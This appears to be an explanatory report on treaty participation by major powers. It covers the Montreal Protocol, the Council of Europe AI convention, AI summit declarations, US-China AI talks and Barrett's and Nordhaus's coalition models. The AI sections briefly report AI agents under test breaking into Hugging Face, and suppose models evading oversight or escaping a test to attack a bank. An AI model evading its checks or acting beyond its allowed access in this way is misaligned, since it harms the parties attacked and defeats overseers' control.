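Casualties have also risen, but not because of the withdrawals. Mines and other explosives left by wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and the first three withdrawals took effect only in the last days of that year. About half of the victims were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty. Both sides in Myanmar's civil war lay mines, while many Syrian victims were returning home after Bashar al-Assad's government fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

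## How every major power came to join the ozone treaty

Every member state of the United Nations, including the United States, China and Russia, belongs to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Governments adopted it in 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids because they are cheap, stable and neither toxic nor flammable. Their stability lets them drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape, so a country outside the treaty can benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own, as with carbon dioxide.

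Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the European Community thought the science too speculative. In March 1985 governments agreed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and negotiations sped up. The United States wanted to cut CFCs by 95 per cent and the Europeans wanted only a freeze. In Montreal they settled on a cut of 50 per cent from 1986 levels by 1998.

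### A start condition, a trade ban and a ten-year delay

To enter into force, the Protocol needed 11 ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption in 1986. The earliest possible date was 1 January 1989, according to the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) lists 1986 consumption for 20 countries and regions, with the United States accounting for about 32 per cent of the total and the European Community for 30 per cent. If either had stayed out, nearly all the other large consumers would have had to ratify. China's share was 4 per cent and India's 0.2 per cent, so neither could block the treaty. The Community and most of its members ratified between 16 and 30 December 1988, and the Protocol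 entered into force on 1 January.

Article 18 forbids reservations, but the negotiators wrote special terms into the text. One clause let a country add the output of CFC plants already under construction to its 1986 baseline, if its national legislation had provided for them before 1987. This suited the Soviet five-year plan, though the clause does not name the Soviet Union. Another clause let the European Community meet its consumption limits jointly.

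Article 4 restricts trade with states outside the treaty (non-parties). From 1990 parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons (used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties. They later banned imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1993 a party that exported CFCs to a non-party had to count them as its own consumption, which gave exporters a reason to press their customers to join. A non-party could avoid the import bans by meeting the Protocol's limits and reporting its data.

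The negotiators also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. This would have covered much of the electronics trade, because factories cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. The parties dropped the idea in 1993 after experts advised that detecting traces of CFCs in such goods would be very expensive or impossible. According to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), trade restrictions in environmental treaties aim to give states a reason to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting without making an effort themselves.

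Article 5 gave developing countries more time. Those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each cut by ten years, as long as they stayed below that level. China used about 0.04 kilograms per person in 1986. At 0.3 kilograms, its population of more than a billion would have used about 320,000 tonnes a year, nearly as much as the United States used in 1986. The delay was generous, but the other parties could not protect the ozone layer for long unless China accepted limits too.

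### Money for China and India

China and India argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay for the solution. Neither had joined by late 1989, although the trade ban and the ten-year delay had been in the text for two years.

In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense the treaty causes, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Rich countries contribute on the scale the UN uses for its own budget. They set aside 160 million dollars for the first three years, plus 80 million to cover the entry of China and India. Seven developed and seven developing countries run the Fund, and a decision put to a vote needs two thirds of each group. China joined on 14 June 1991, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of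 the Ozone Layer*, and India joined a year later.

The parties also strengthened the treaty in London. They can vote to bring forward the deadline for a chemical the treaty already controls, though in practice they decide by consensus. The decision binds every party six months later. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The others count as non-parties for trade in that chemical. Using both methods, the parties moved from halving CFCs to ending their production in rich countries by 1996, except for a few essential uses.

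The delay for developing countries allowed China and India to use more CFCs and halons. Between 1986 and 1994 consumption almost doubled in China and almost tripled in India, while the European Union cut its own by 88 per cent.

### Why the United States wanted the treaty

The US Senate approved the Protocol unanimously in March 1988. Ronald Reagan's officials had disagreed about how far to cut CFCs until his economic advisers calculated that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs. The Environmental Protection Agency reached a similar result. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces the agency's 1988 estimates from a book by the economist Scott Barrett. The money figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

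| | No controls | The United States acts alone | All parties act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits | None | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | None | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | None | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States would gain even if no other country acted. Acting alone would barely change the ozone layer in 2100, but it would slow ozone loss for decades and so prevent many cancers. If other countries also acted, the United States would gain a further $2,202 billion at no extra domestic cost. The entire first Multilateral Fund was about 0.01 per cent of that sum.

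The agency projected deaths up to 2165 and gave considerable weight to distant ones, so the totals are very uncertain. But even if the benefits of acting alone had been 98 per cent lower, they would still have exceeded the costs. Sunstein concludes that domestic costs and benefits largely decided the American position and also explain why the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

The chemical companies made the decision easier. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had told a Senate panel in the 1970s that the ozone theory was "purely speculative". In 1986 it backed an international freeze on emissions and said it could sell substitutes in volume within five years, given the right incentives. Sunstein suggests that DuPont was worried about its public image, earned little from CFCs and expected to do better than foreign rivals in selling substitutes. A more expensive substitute would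 also sell badly if competitors could keep making CFCs, so DuPont wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty.

Britain's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries, had less to sell in place of CFCs, and the British government resisted deep cuts in 1987. By 1990 the company also saw a market for substitutes, and the European Community was calling for a complete phase-out. Many users then found that they needed no new chemical. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

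### Exemptions and cheating inside the treaty

Although the treaty has universal membership, not every party met every deadline. Russia was still producing CFCs after the 1996 phase-out date. The other parties responded mainly by offering money from another international fund, while Russia restricted its exports. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000.

The United States obtained its largest exemption for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers use to fumigate soil. In 1997 the parties agreed that rich countries would phase it out by 2005, except for "critical uses". American strawberry and tomato growers said that the alternatives were too expensive or did not work well enough. The exemption for 2005 was more than a third of the country's 1991 baseline, which was above the ordinary limit of 30 per cent for the previous two years. American officials had to justify each request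 to the other parties, which approved the amounts year by year. This made the exemption easier to reduce than the permanent farm waiver that the United States won under the GATT in 1955. The requests shrank, and the last exemption covered 2016. Fumigating shipments to stop pests from crossing borders is still exempt in every country.

A more serious breach came from China. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, in the air had been falling more slowly than expected since about 2012. Parties had reported almost no production for years, so somebody was probably making it illegally. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The extra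 emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year.

Undercover investigators had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China said that its own inspections had found only small amounts, but it tightened enforcement, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019. The Protocol has no inspectors and relies on governments to report their own data. Scientists could detect this violation only because the gas escapes into the air and has a recognisable chemical signature, so a factory that leaked nothing would have been much harder to find.

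### The Kigali Amendment

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2008 Barrett argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal would control such gases better than Kyoto did. The parties took a similar course in October 2016 by adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda.

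The amendment again gives countries different timetables. Rich countries must cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, China by 80 per cent by 2045, and India by 85 per cent by 2047. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties begins only in 2033.

The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022, with 21 Republicans in favour. Congress had already ordered nearly the same cuts in a law of December 2020, and American manufacturers supported both measures because they had substitutes to sell. Senators also voted 96 to 0 to instruct the secretary of state to propose that the Montreal Protocol stop treating China as a developing country. The Senate had made much the same complaint about the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but this time most senators voted for the treaty anyway. By 2025 more than 160 parties had ratified the amendment, including the United States, China, Russia,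 India, Britain, France and the European Union. About thirty had not, including several oil producers with very hot climates.

### Trade sanctions, low costs or self-interest?

Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade ban. He argues that the threat of a ban was credible because a ban would protect the parties' own industries from competitors outside the treaty, and that the threat worked so well that the parties never had to carry it out. The ban on importing CFCs did take legal effect in 1990, before China and South Korea had joined, but within a few years hardly any producers remained outside the treaty.

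South Korea is the best evidence for his view. It could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, and it expected giving them up to cost far more than any help it would get from the Multilateral Fund. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, mostly made with CFCs, and the parties were still considering a ban on such goods when it joined in 1992. The OECD lists other reasons for joining, including technical help and the knowledge that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs.

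The trade ban cannot explain the American decision, because the United States had helped design it and expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if other countries did not. The ban was also not enough to bring in China and India, which stayed out until they were offered money at the London meeting. It may have been enough for smaller consumers. The OECD says that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined before that meeting, but the Foreign and Commonwealth Office lists about twenty that had ratified or acceded by late 1989, before the Fund existed, including Egypt, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria and Thailand. Many small consumers depended on imported CFCs, which would have been harder to buy if they stayed out of the treaty, and joining allowed them to keep using CFCs for another ten years.

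A rival explanation is that the Protocol mostly recorded cuts that governments would have made anyway. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found evidence for this in 1997, and many countries did reduce their emissions before the treaty required it. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, tested the idea by estimating how CFC production changed as countries grew richer, using data from about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, before the Protocol took effect. Production per person rose with income until income reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 prices, and then began to fall. Extending this pattern into the future, they projected that world production would triple within fifty years.

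Their projection suggests that rich countries would have cut CFCs out of self-interest, but that poorer ones would have increased production for decades. The estimate is rough because 13 years of data cannot show how China would have behaved in 2030 or how cheap the substitutes would have become without a treaty. It still fits the order in which states joined better than Murdoch and Sandler's explanation does, since rich countries joined first and the large developing countries held out for payment.

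Low costs helped all these inducements work. Substitutes for methyl bromide were less satisfactory than those for CFCs. Although the treaty's membership, trade rules and Fund were much the same for both, the United States, which had pushed hardest for deep cuts in 1987, spent more than a decade asking for methyl bromide exemptions.

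## Who signed the first AI declarations and the first AI convention

No multilateral treaty on AI is in force yet. The Council of Europe opened the first AI convention for signature in 2024, and only the European Union had ratified it by October 2026. Governments have otherwise signed declarations, which create no legal duties. The United States and China both signed the broadest declaration, but each has stayed out of others.

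| Instrument | Date | Legal force | United States | China | Main exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Hague call to action on military AI | February 2023 | None | Signed | Signed | No limits on particular weapons |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | None | Signed | Signed | No limits on building or releasing models |
| Seoul ministerial statement | May 2024 | None | Signed | Did not sign | Risk thresholds left for later |
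| Council of Europe convention | September 2024 | Binding once in force | Signed, not ratified | Cannot join yet | Defence, most research and, if a party chooses, national security |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | None | Signed | Did not sign | No limits on particular weapons |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | None | Did not sign | Signed | Hardly anything on catastrophic risks |
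| UN scientific panel and dialogue | August 2025 | UN resolution without duties for states | Voted against appointing the panel | Voted for it | Military AI |
| A Coruña principles on military AI | February 2026 | None | Did not sign | Did not sign | Information that states withhold for national security |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | None | Signed | Signed | Anything beyond voluntary projects |
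| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | None | Did not sign | Did not sign | Proposes rules but creates none |
| US-China dialogue | September 2026 | No published agreement with legal duties | Takes part | Takes part | All other governments |

### A convention with one ratification

The Council of Europe adopted its convention on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The convention applies human rights law to the use of AI and does not limit how capable a system may be. According to the Council of Europe's website, the main duties of parties are to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to take steps to reduce them. Parties must also ensure that people affected by a system can get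 enough information to challenge its decisions, have somewhere to complain, and are told when they are dealing with an AI system.

If a city used an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, the convention would require it to keep records that a rejected applicant could use to contest the decision. If the country's intelligence service used a similar system to screen messages, the government would not have to apply the convention, though the service would still have to respect international law and democratic institutions. If the army used one to choose targets, the convention would not apply at all, because it excludes national defence.

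The convention also excludes research and development, unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model without coming under the convention until it tested the model on the public or released it. This exclusion matters more for frontier AI than for AI used to handle housing benefit, because some of the dangers that worry researchers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could arise before release.

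The negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The United States wanted the convention to cover public authorities and let each party decide whether to include companies, while the European Commission wanted companies included. Under the compromise, the convention fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a party can apply the convention's obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks, and it must declare which it has chosen. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations made so far. Norway will apply the obligations to companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act, which already regulates them. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying any.

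The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament had approved ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the five. None of the EU's member states has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories, which include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

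By 23 October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, and even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, it could not have entered into force before February 2027. Kyoto needed 55 ratifications, so five is a very low threshold, and no state has a veto, so the delay has little to do with the major powers.

Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an argument by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty, but governments get most of the credit for supporting it when they sign. Ratification requires parliamentary time and sometimes new laws. It would also create a conference of the parties, which has no power to punish but could gradually build shared expectations about what the convention requires.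 Jimoh's account is plausible, though two years is not unusually long for ratifying a treaty, and several governments signed only in 2025 or 2026.

The United States signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024, in the last months of Joe Biden's presidency. It has not ratified it, and Donald Trump is unlikely to try because he opposes international regulation of AI, but the Dutch database still lists the American signature. The convention could suit a later president fairly well. American officials helped write it, it excludes defence, and the only reservation it permits lets federal countries limit their commitments on matters that belong to their constituent states.

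China took no part in the negotiations and cannot sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe could invite China to accede, but only if every party agreed. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and would need an invitation too.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, France and Britain, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Britain had not invited Russia. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to study the risks together but did not commit to any limits. China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, argued in his speech that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use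 AI.

The agreement between the major powers was already narrower on the second day. A smaller group of governments, which included the United States, Britain and the EU but not China, discussed with leading AI companies how governments could test new models before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the texts became more specific and China stopped signing. Ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples included models that help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. The United States, Britain and India signed the ministers' statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign, though a Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined fifteen others in making separate voluntary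 safety commitments.

The ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then Trump was president, and the French hosts had changed the summit's focus. About sixty countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that was mainly about access, jobs and energy use and set no thresholds.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a new industry and warned other governments against partnerships with authoritarian regimes. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Some commentators suspected that Britain mainly wanted to stay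 close to Washington. British officials denied this, and their stated reason is consistent with Britain's emphasis on security at Bletchley.

India held the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration had 88 signatories, including the United States, China and two international organisations. It called for secure and trustworthy AI and listed voluntary projects, such as shared tools and wider access to computing power. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". His position was consistent with supporting the declaration, which did not establish any global governance.

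The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of progress. It roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, but the Seoul ministers came closer to defining a dangerous model than either of the larger groups did.

### The military summits

None of these four summits covered weapons in detail. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of meetings on military AI, known as REAIM, and the major powers' support for it has fallen with each meeting.

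At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, around sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action on using military AI responsibly. The Dutch hosts had not invited Russia, and India did not sign. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about the same number supported a longer "blueprint for action", which discussed human control and the testing of military systems. The United States signed again, but China did not.

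Press reports often confuse the two lists. For example, a Reuters article republished by Asia Financial treats the two meetings together and describes the supporters as excluding China, which is true only of 2024. This confusion obscures the fact that China supported the first text before leaving the process.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its document. The United States did not sign this time, and neither did China. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Ukraine signed. The document contains 20 principles. Signatories affirm human responsibility for weapons that use AI, support clear chains of command, and agree to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". They also endorse risk assessments, thorough testing and training for the people who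 operate these systems.

Signatures fell from about 60 to 35, although the document is no more binding than its predecessors. Delegates gave Reuters two reasons. Some governments hesitated to sign joint texts while relations between the United States and Europe were so uncertain. Others disliked endorsing more concrete policies, according to Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. He added that Russia and China were moving very fast.

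China is open in principle to rules on military AI. In a later joint statement with the Netherlands, reported by El Balad, it supported multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. This is consistent with its preference for the UN over meetings that American allies organise. The position also constrains China little, since the UN is far from an agreement on military AI.

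### The UN panel and China's proposed organisation

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy systems, and China proposed the other, on helping developing countries build their own expertise. Each government supported the other's resolution.

In August 2025 the Assembly set up an expert panel and an annual meeting, both limited to non-military AI, again without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess the evidence but may not tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

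The American position had hardened by February 2026, when the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members. China was among the 117 countries in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel is a group of scientists who can only write reports, so the American vote shows that the Trump administration objects to UN involvement itself, as well as to binding rules.

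China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the UN to be "the main channel" for AI governance and describes talks with Washington as a useful addition, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In the UN, China can count on support from many developing countries that want access to the technology and fear rules made by a few rich states.

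In July 2025 China's prime minister, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), probably based in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share technology with developing countries and coordinate rules. India has stayed out, which The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) attributes to distrust between India and China. The United States will not support a scientific panel at the UN, so it is very unlikely to join an organisation based in China.

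The Biden administration signed every major AI text it was offered, including the only treaty. The Trump administration has declined the Paris statement, the A Coruña principles and the UN panel, but it signed in New Delhi and has gone further than Biden's in talks with China. It avoids texts that might lead to international supervision of American companies, but will still sign general statements or make arrangements directly with a rival.

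### The call for control of frontier models

In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly's annual meeting in New York, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. Neither did Britain, India, Japan or South Korea, all of which had hosted or signed earlier declarations.

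The Tribune describes three groups of proposals. Companies should publish safety protocols, backed by compulsory testing and outside review. Governments should develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. The UN should consider creating a body that could set standards, check compliance and convene states when a system passes a dangerous level of capability. The leaders had the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind, though the call itself creates no agency and imposes no duties.

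They cited cases in which AI systems had got around safety checks. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's scientific panel said the incident had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

The call is more specific than any of the summit declarations, but it is not legally binding, and the United States and China did not sign it, just as they did not join the landmine ban. The signatories can regulate AI in their own countries, but the most advanced developers are American and Chinese. The EU can still influence these developers because they want to sell in its market, and a larger group of countries acting together could do the same. However, a body that inspected frontier models would need access to laboratories in the United States and China.

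India's absence is harder to interpret. According to the Tribune, India has long argued that governance must not freeze the gap between advanced and developing countries, a concern the call also mentions. India also belongs to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The newspaper concludes that the government wants to keep its options open.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

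American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for a single round of talks on AI. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The current talks began in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism".

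At the summit on 23 to 25 September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Chinese official statements still use "artificial intelligence".

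Neither government has published rules for the channel. The Tribune compares it to the Cold War's telephone and telegraph links and points out that the two superpowers knew what a nuclear incident looked like. An AI incident has no agreed definition. Nobody has said, for instance, whether China would have to tell the United States if a Chinese model escaped from a test and attacked a bank in Singapore, or how soon and in how much detail. A government might also hesitate to report a failure that revealed how advanced its systems were.

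Chinese negotiators seem to recognise the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out three topics for the next meeting in an article republished by Wallstreetcn as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the two sides should agree how to classify risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control; decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to do so; and give more countries a voice. Bessent described a partly different agenda on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. Gilad Abiri, writing for Caixin (2026), wanted the talks to cover what developers must do before they release a system.

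The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the governments had scheduled the meeting for 27 November. It is unclear whether it took place, but Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

Bessent said on television the next day that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The agreement would be broader than the 2024 one between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. The official accounts of the 2024 meeting included that agreement, while VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from Shenzhen included the new one. In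 its account, China said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out.

Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, they have left the important terms open. Keeping humans in charge could mean that a commander must approve every strike, or only that a commander approves a whole campaign and lets software choose each target. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

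The two governments also give different reasons for talking. Xi says both countries have a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington, he said the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and China objected.

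Because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations, it may depend on them. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and the presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. China could suspend the AI talks just as easily, since neither government has signed anything that requires it to attend.

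## Why major powers stay out or join halfway

No authority can make a state join a treaty or stay in one, so a treaty lasts only while its parties prefer it to the alternatives. Economists have used this fact to predict how many states will join. Political scientists have looked more at domestic politics, national attitudes and what a powerful state can get on its own. Each explanation fits some, but not all, of the treaties on subjects from the law of the sea to the ozone layer.

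### A treaty among ten equal states

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies agreements that can survive without an outside enforcer. In a self-enforcing agreement, no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose ten equal states pollute the same sea. Each state that cuts its pollution pays $3.5 billion and gives every state, including itself, a benefit worth $1 billion. A state that acted alone would lose $2.5 billion, so no state acts alone. If all ten act, each pays $3.5 billion and gains $10 billion, which leaves it $6.5 billion better off.

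But full membership would not last. If one state left and the other nine carried on, it would still gain 9 and contribute nothing, leaving it 2.5 better off than before. The same is true at every size from nine members down to five.

With four members, each gains 4 and gives up 3.5, a net gain of 0.5. If one left, the other three would each gain 3 and give up 3.5, so they would stop contributing too, and the state that left would gain nothing. All four therefore stay. The six outsiders each gain 4 without contributing, but would net only 1.5 by joining as a fifth member, so none of them joins.

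Every state would rather be an outsider than one of the four, and the model does not predict which four will join. A government that can convincingly rule out joining therefore has an advantage. The US Senate's 95–0 vote before Kyoto had some of this effect, whatever the senators intended.

The size of the stable group depends on the cost of acting. In the table, the benefit stays at 1 and the cost varies. The last two columns show the total net gains of all ten states.

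| Cost to each state that acts | Members of the stable group | Total gain with the stable group | Total gain if all ten join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 |

Only two states join when acting is cheap, even though full membership would bring large gains. Membership rises to nine when acting is expensive, but even full membership would then bring little gain. Barrett reached a similarly discouraging conclusion with more general models.

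The example assumes that the three remaining members would stop if the fourth left, but real governments sometimes carry on. The European Union kept its Kyoto target after the United States rejected the Protocol, perhaps because European voters wanted action on climate change. The model is therefore better at explaining why states avoid costly treaties than at predicting how many will join.

### Penalties for staying out

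In the ten-state example, joining a group that would carry on anyway leaves a state 2.5 worse off. A penalty of at least 2.5 on each outsider would make joining at least as good as staying out. To penalize outsiders, the members need an excludable benefit, meaning one they can deny to non-members. They can restrict trade with outsiders, for example, but can't stop them from benefiting from a cleaner sea.

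A small group of members may be unable to penalize an outsider enough to make it join. Suppose that each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5, and that the outsider gains between 2 and 3 by staying out. It will stay out if the treaty has four members, which can reduce its payoff by only 2, but join if there are six, which can reduce it by 3. A treaty that relies on trade penalties therefore needs many members, or a few very large ones, from the start. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer ensured this by requiring ratification by states with two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled before it could enter into force.

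*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) applies the idea to carbon dioxide. A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers roughly a tenth of the damage from its own emissions. If it considers only itself, it will set a carbon price (a charge on each tonne emitted) at about a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. Using the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus estimated that the average carbon price would be about 12 per cent of the best level.

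Members of his proposed club would agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 countries and regions, each of which joined if membership raised its national income. The table gives his estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars a year, if all other high-income countries were members and the carbon price was $25 a tonne.

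| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Gain from joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 per cent | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the change comes from trade. As a member, the United States would gain $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders, though this gain would shrink as more of them joined. It would lose $15.6 billion from other countries' tariffs if it stayed out.

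Nordhaus then tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices with tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $25 a tonne, a 2 per cent tariff was enough for every region to join. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than nine tenths of the possible gain from cooperation. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because many regions refused to join.

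The European Union joined in 83 per cent of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70 per cent, China and Russia in 63 per cent and India in 53 per cent. When Nordhaus started the model with the original group of countries with Kyoto targets and no penalties, every simulation ended with no members.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Nordhaus assumed that governments would first amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But China retaliated against American steel tariffs in 2018 without waiting for a ruling, and large countries would probably respond to a climate tariff the same way. Nordhaus warned of the danger to the trading system. He also left party politics out of the model, so it could not have predicted that the United States would join the Paris Agreement and leave it twice.

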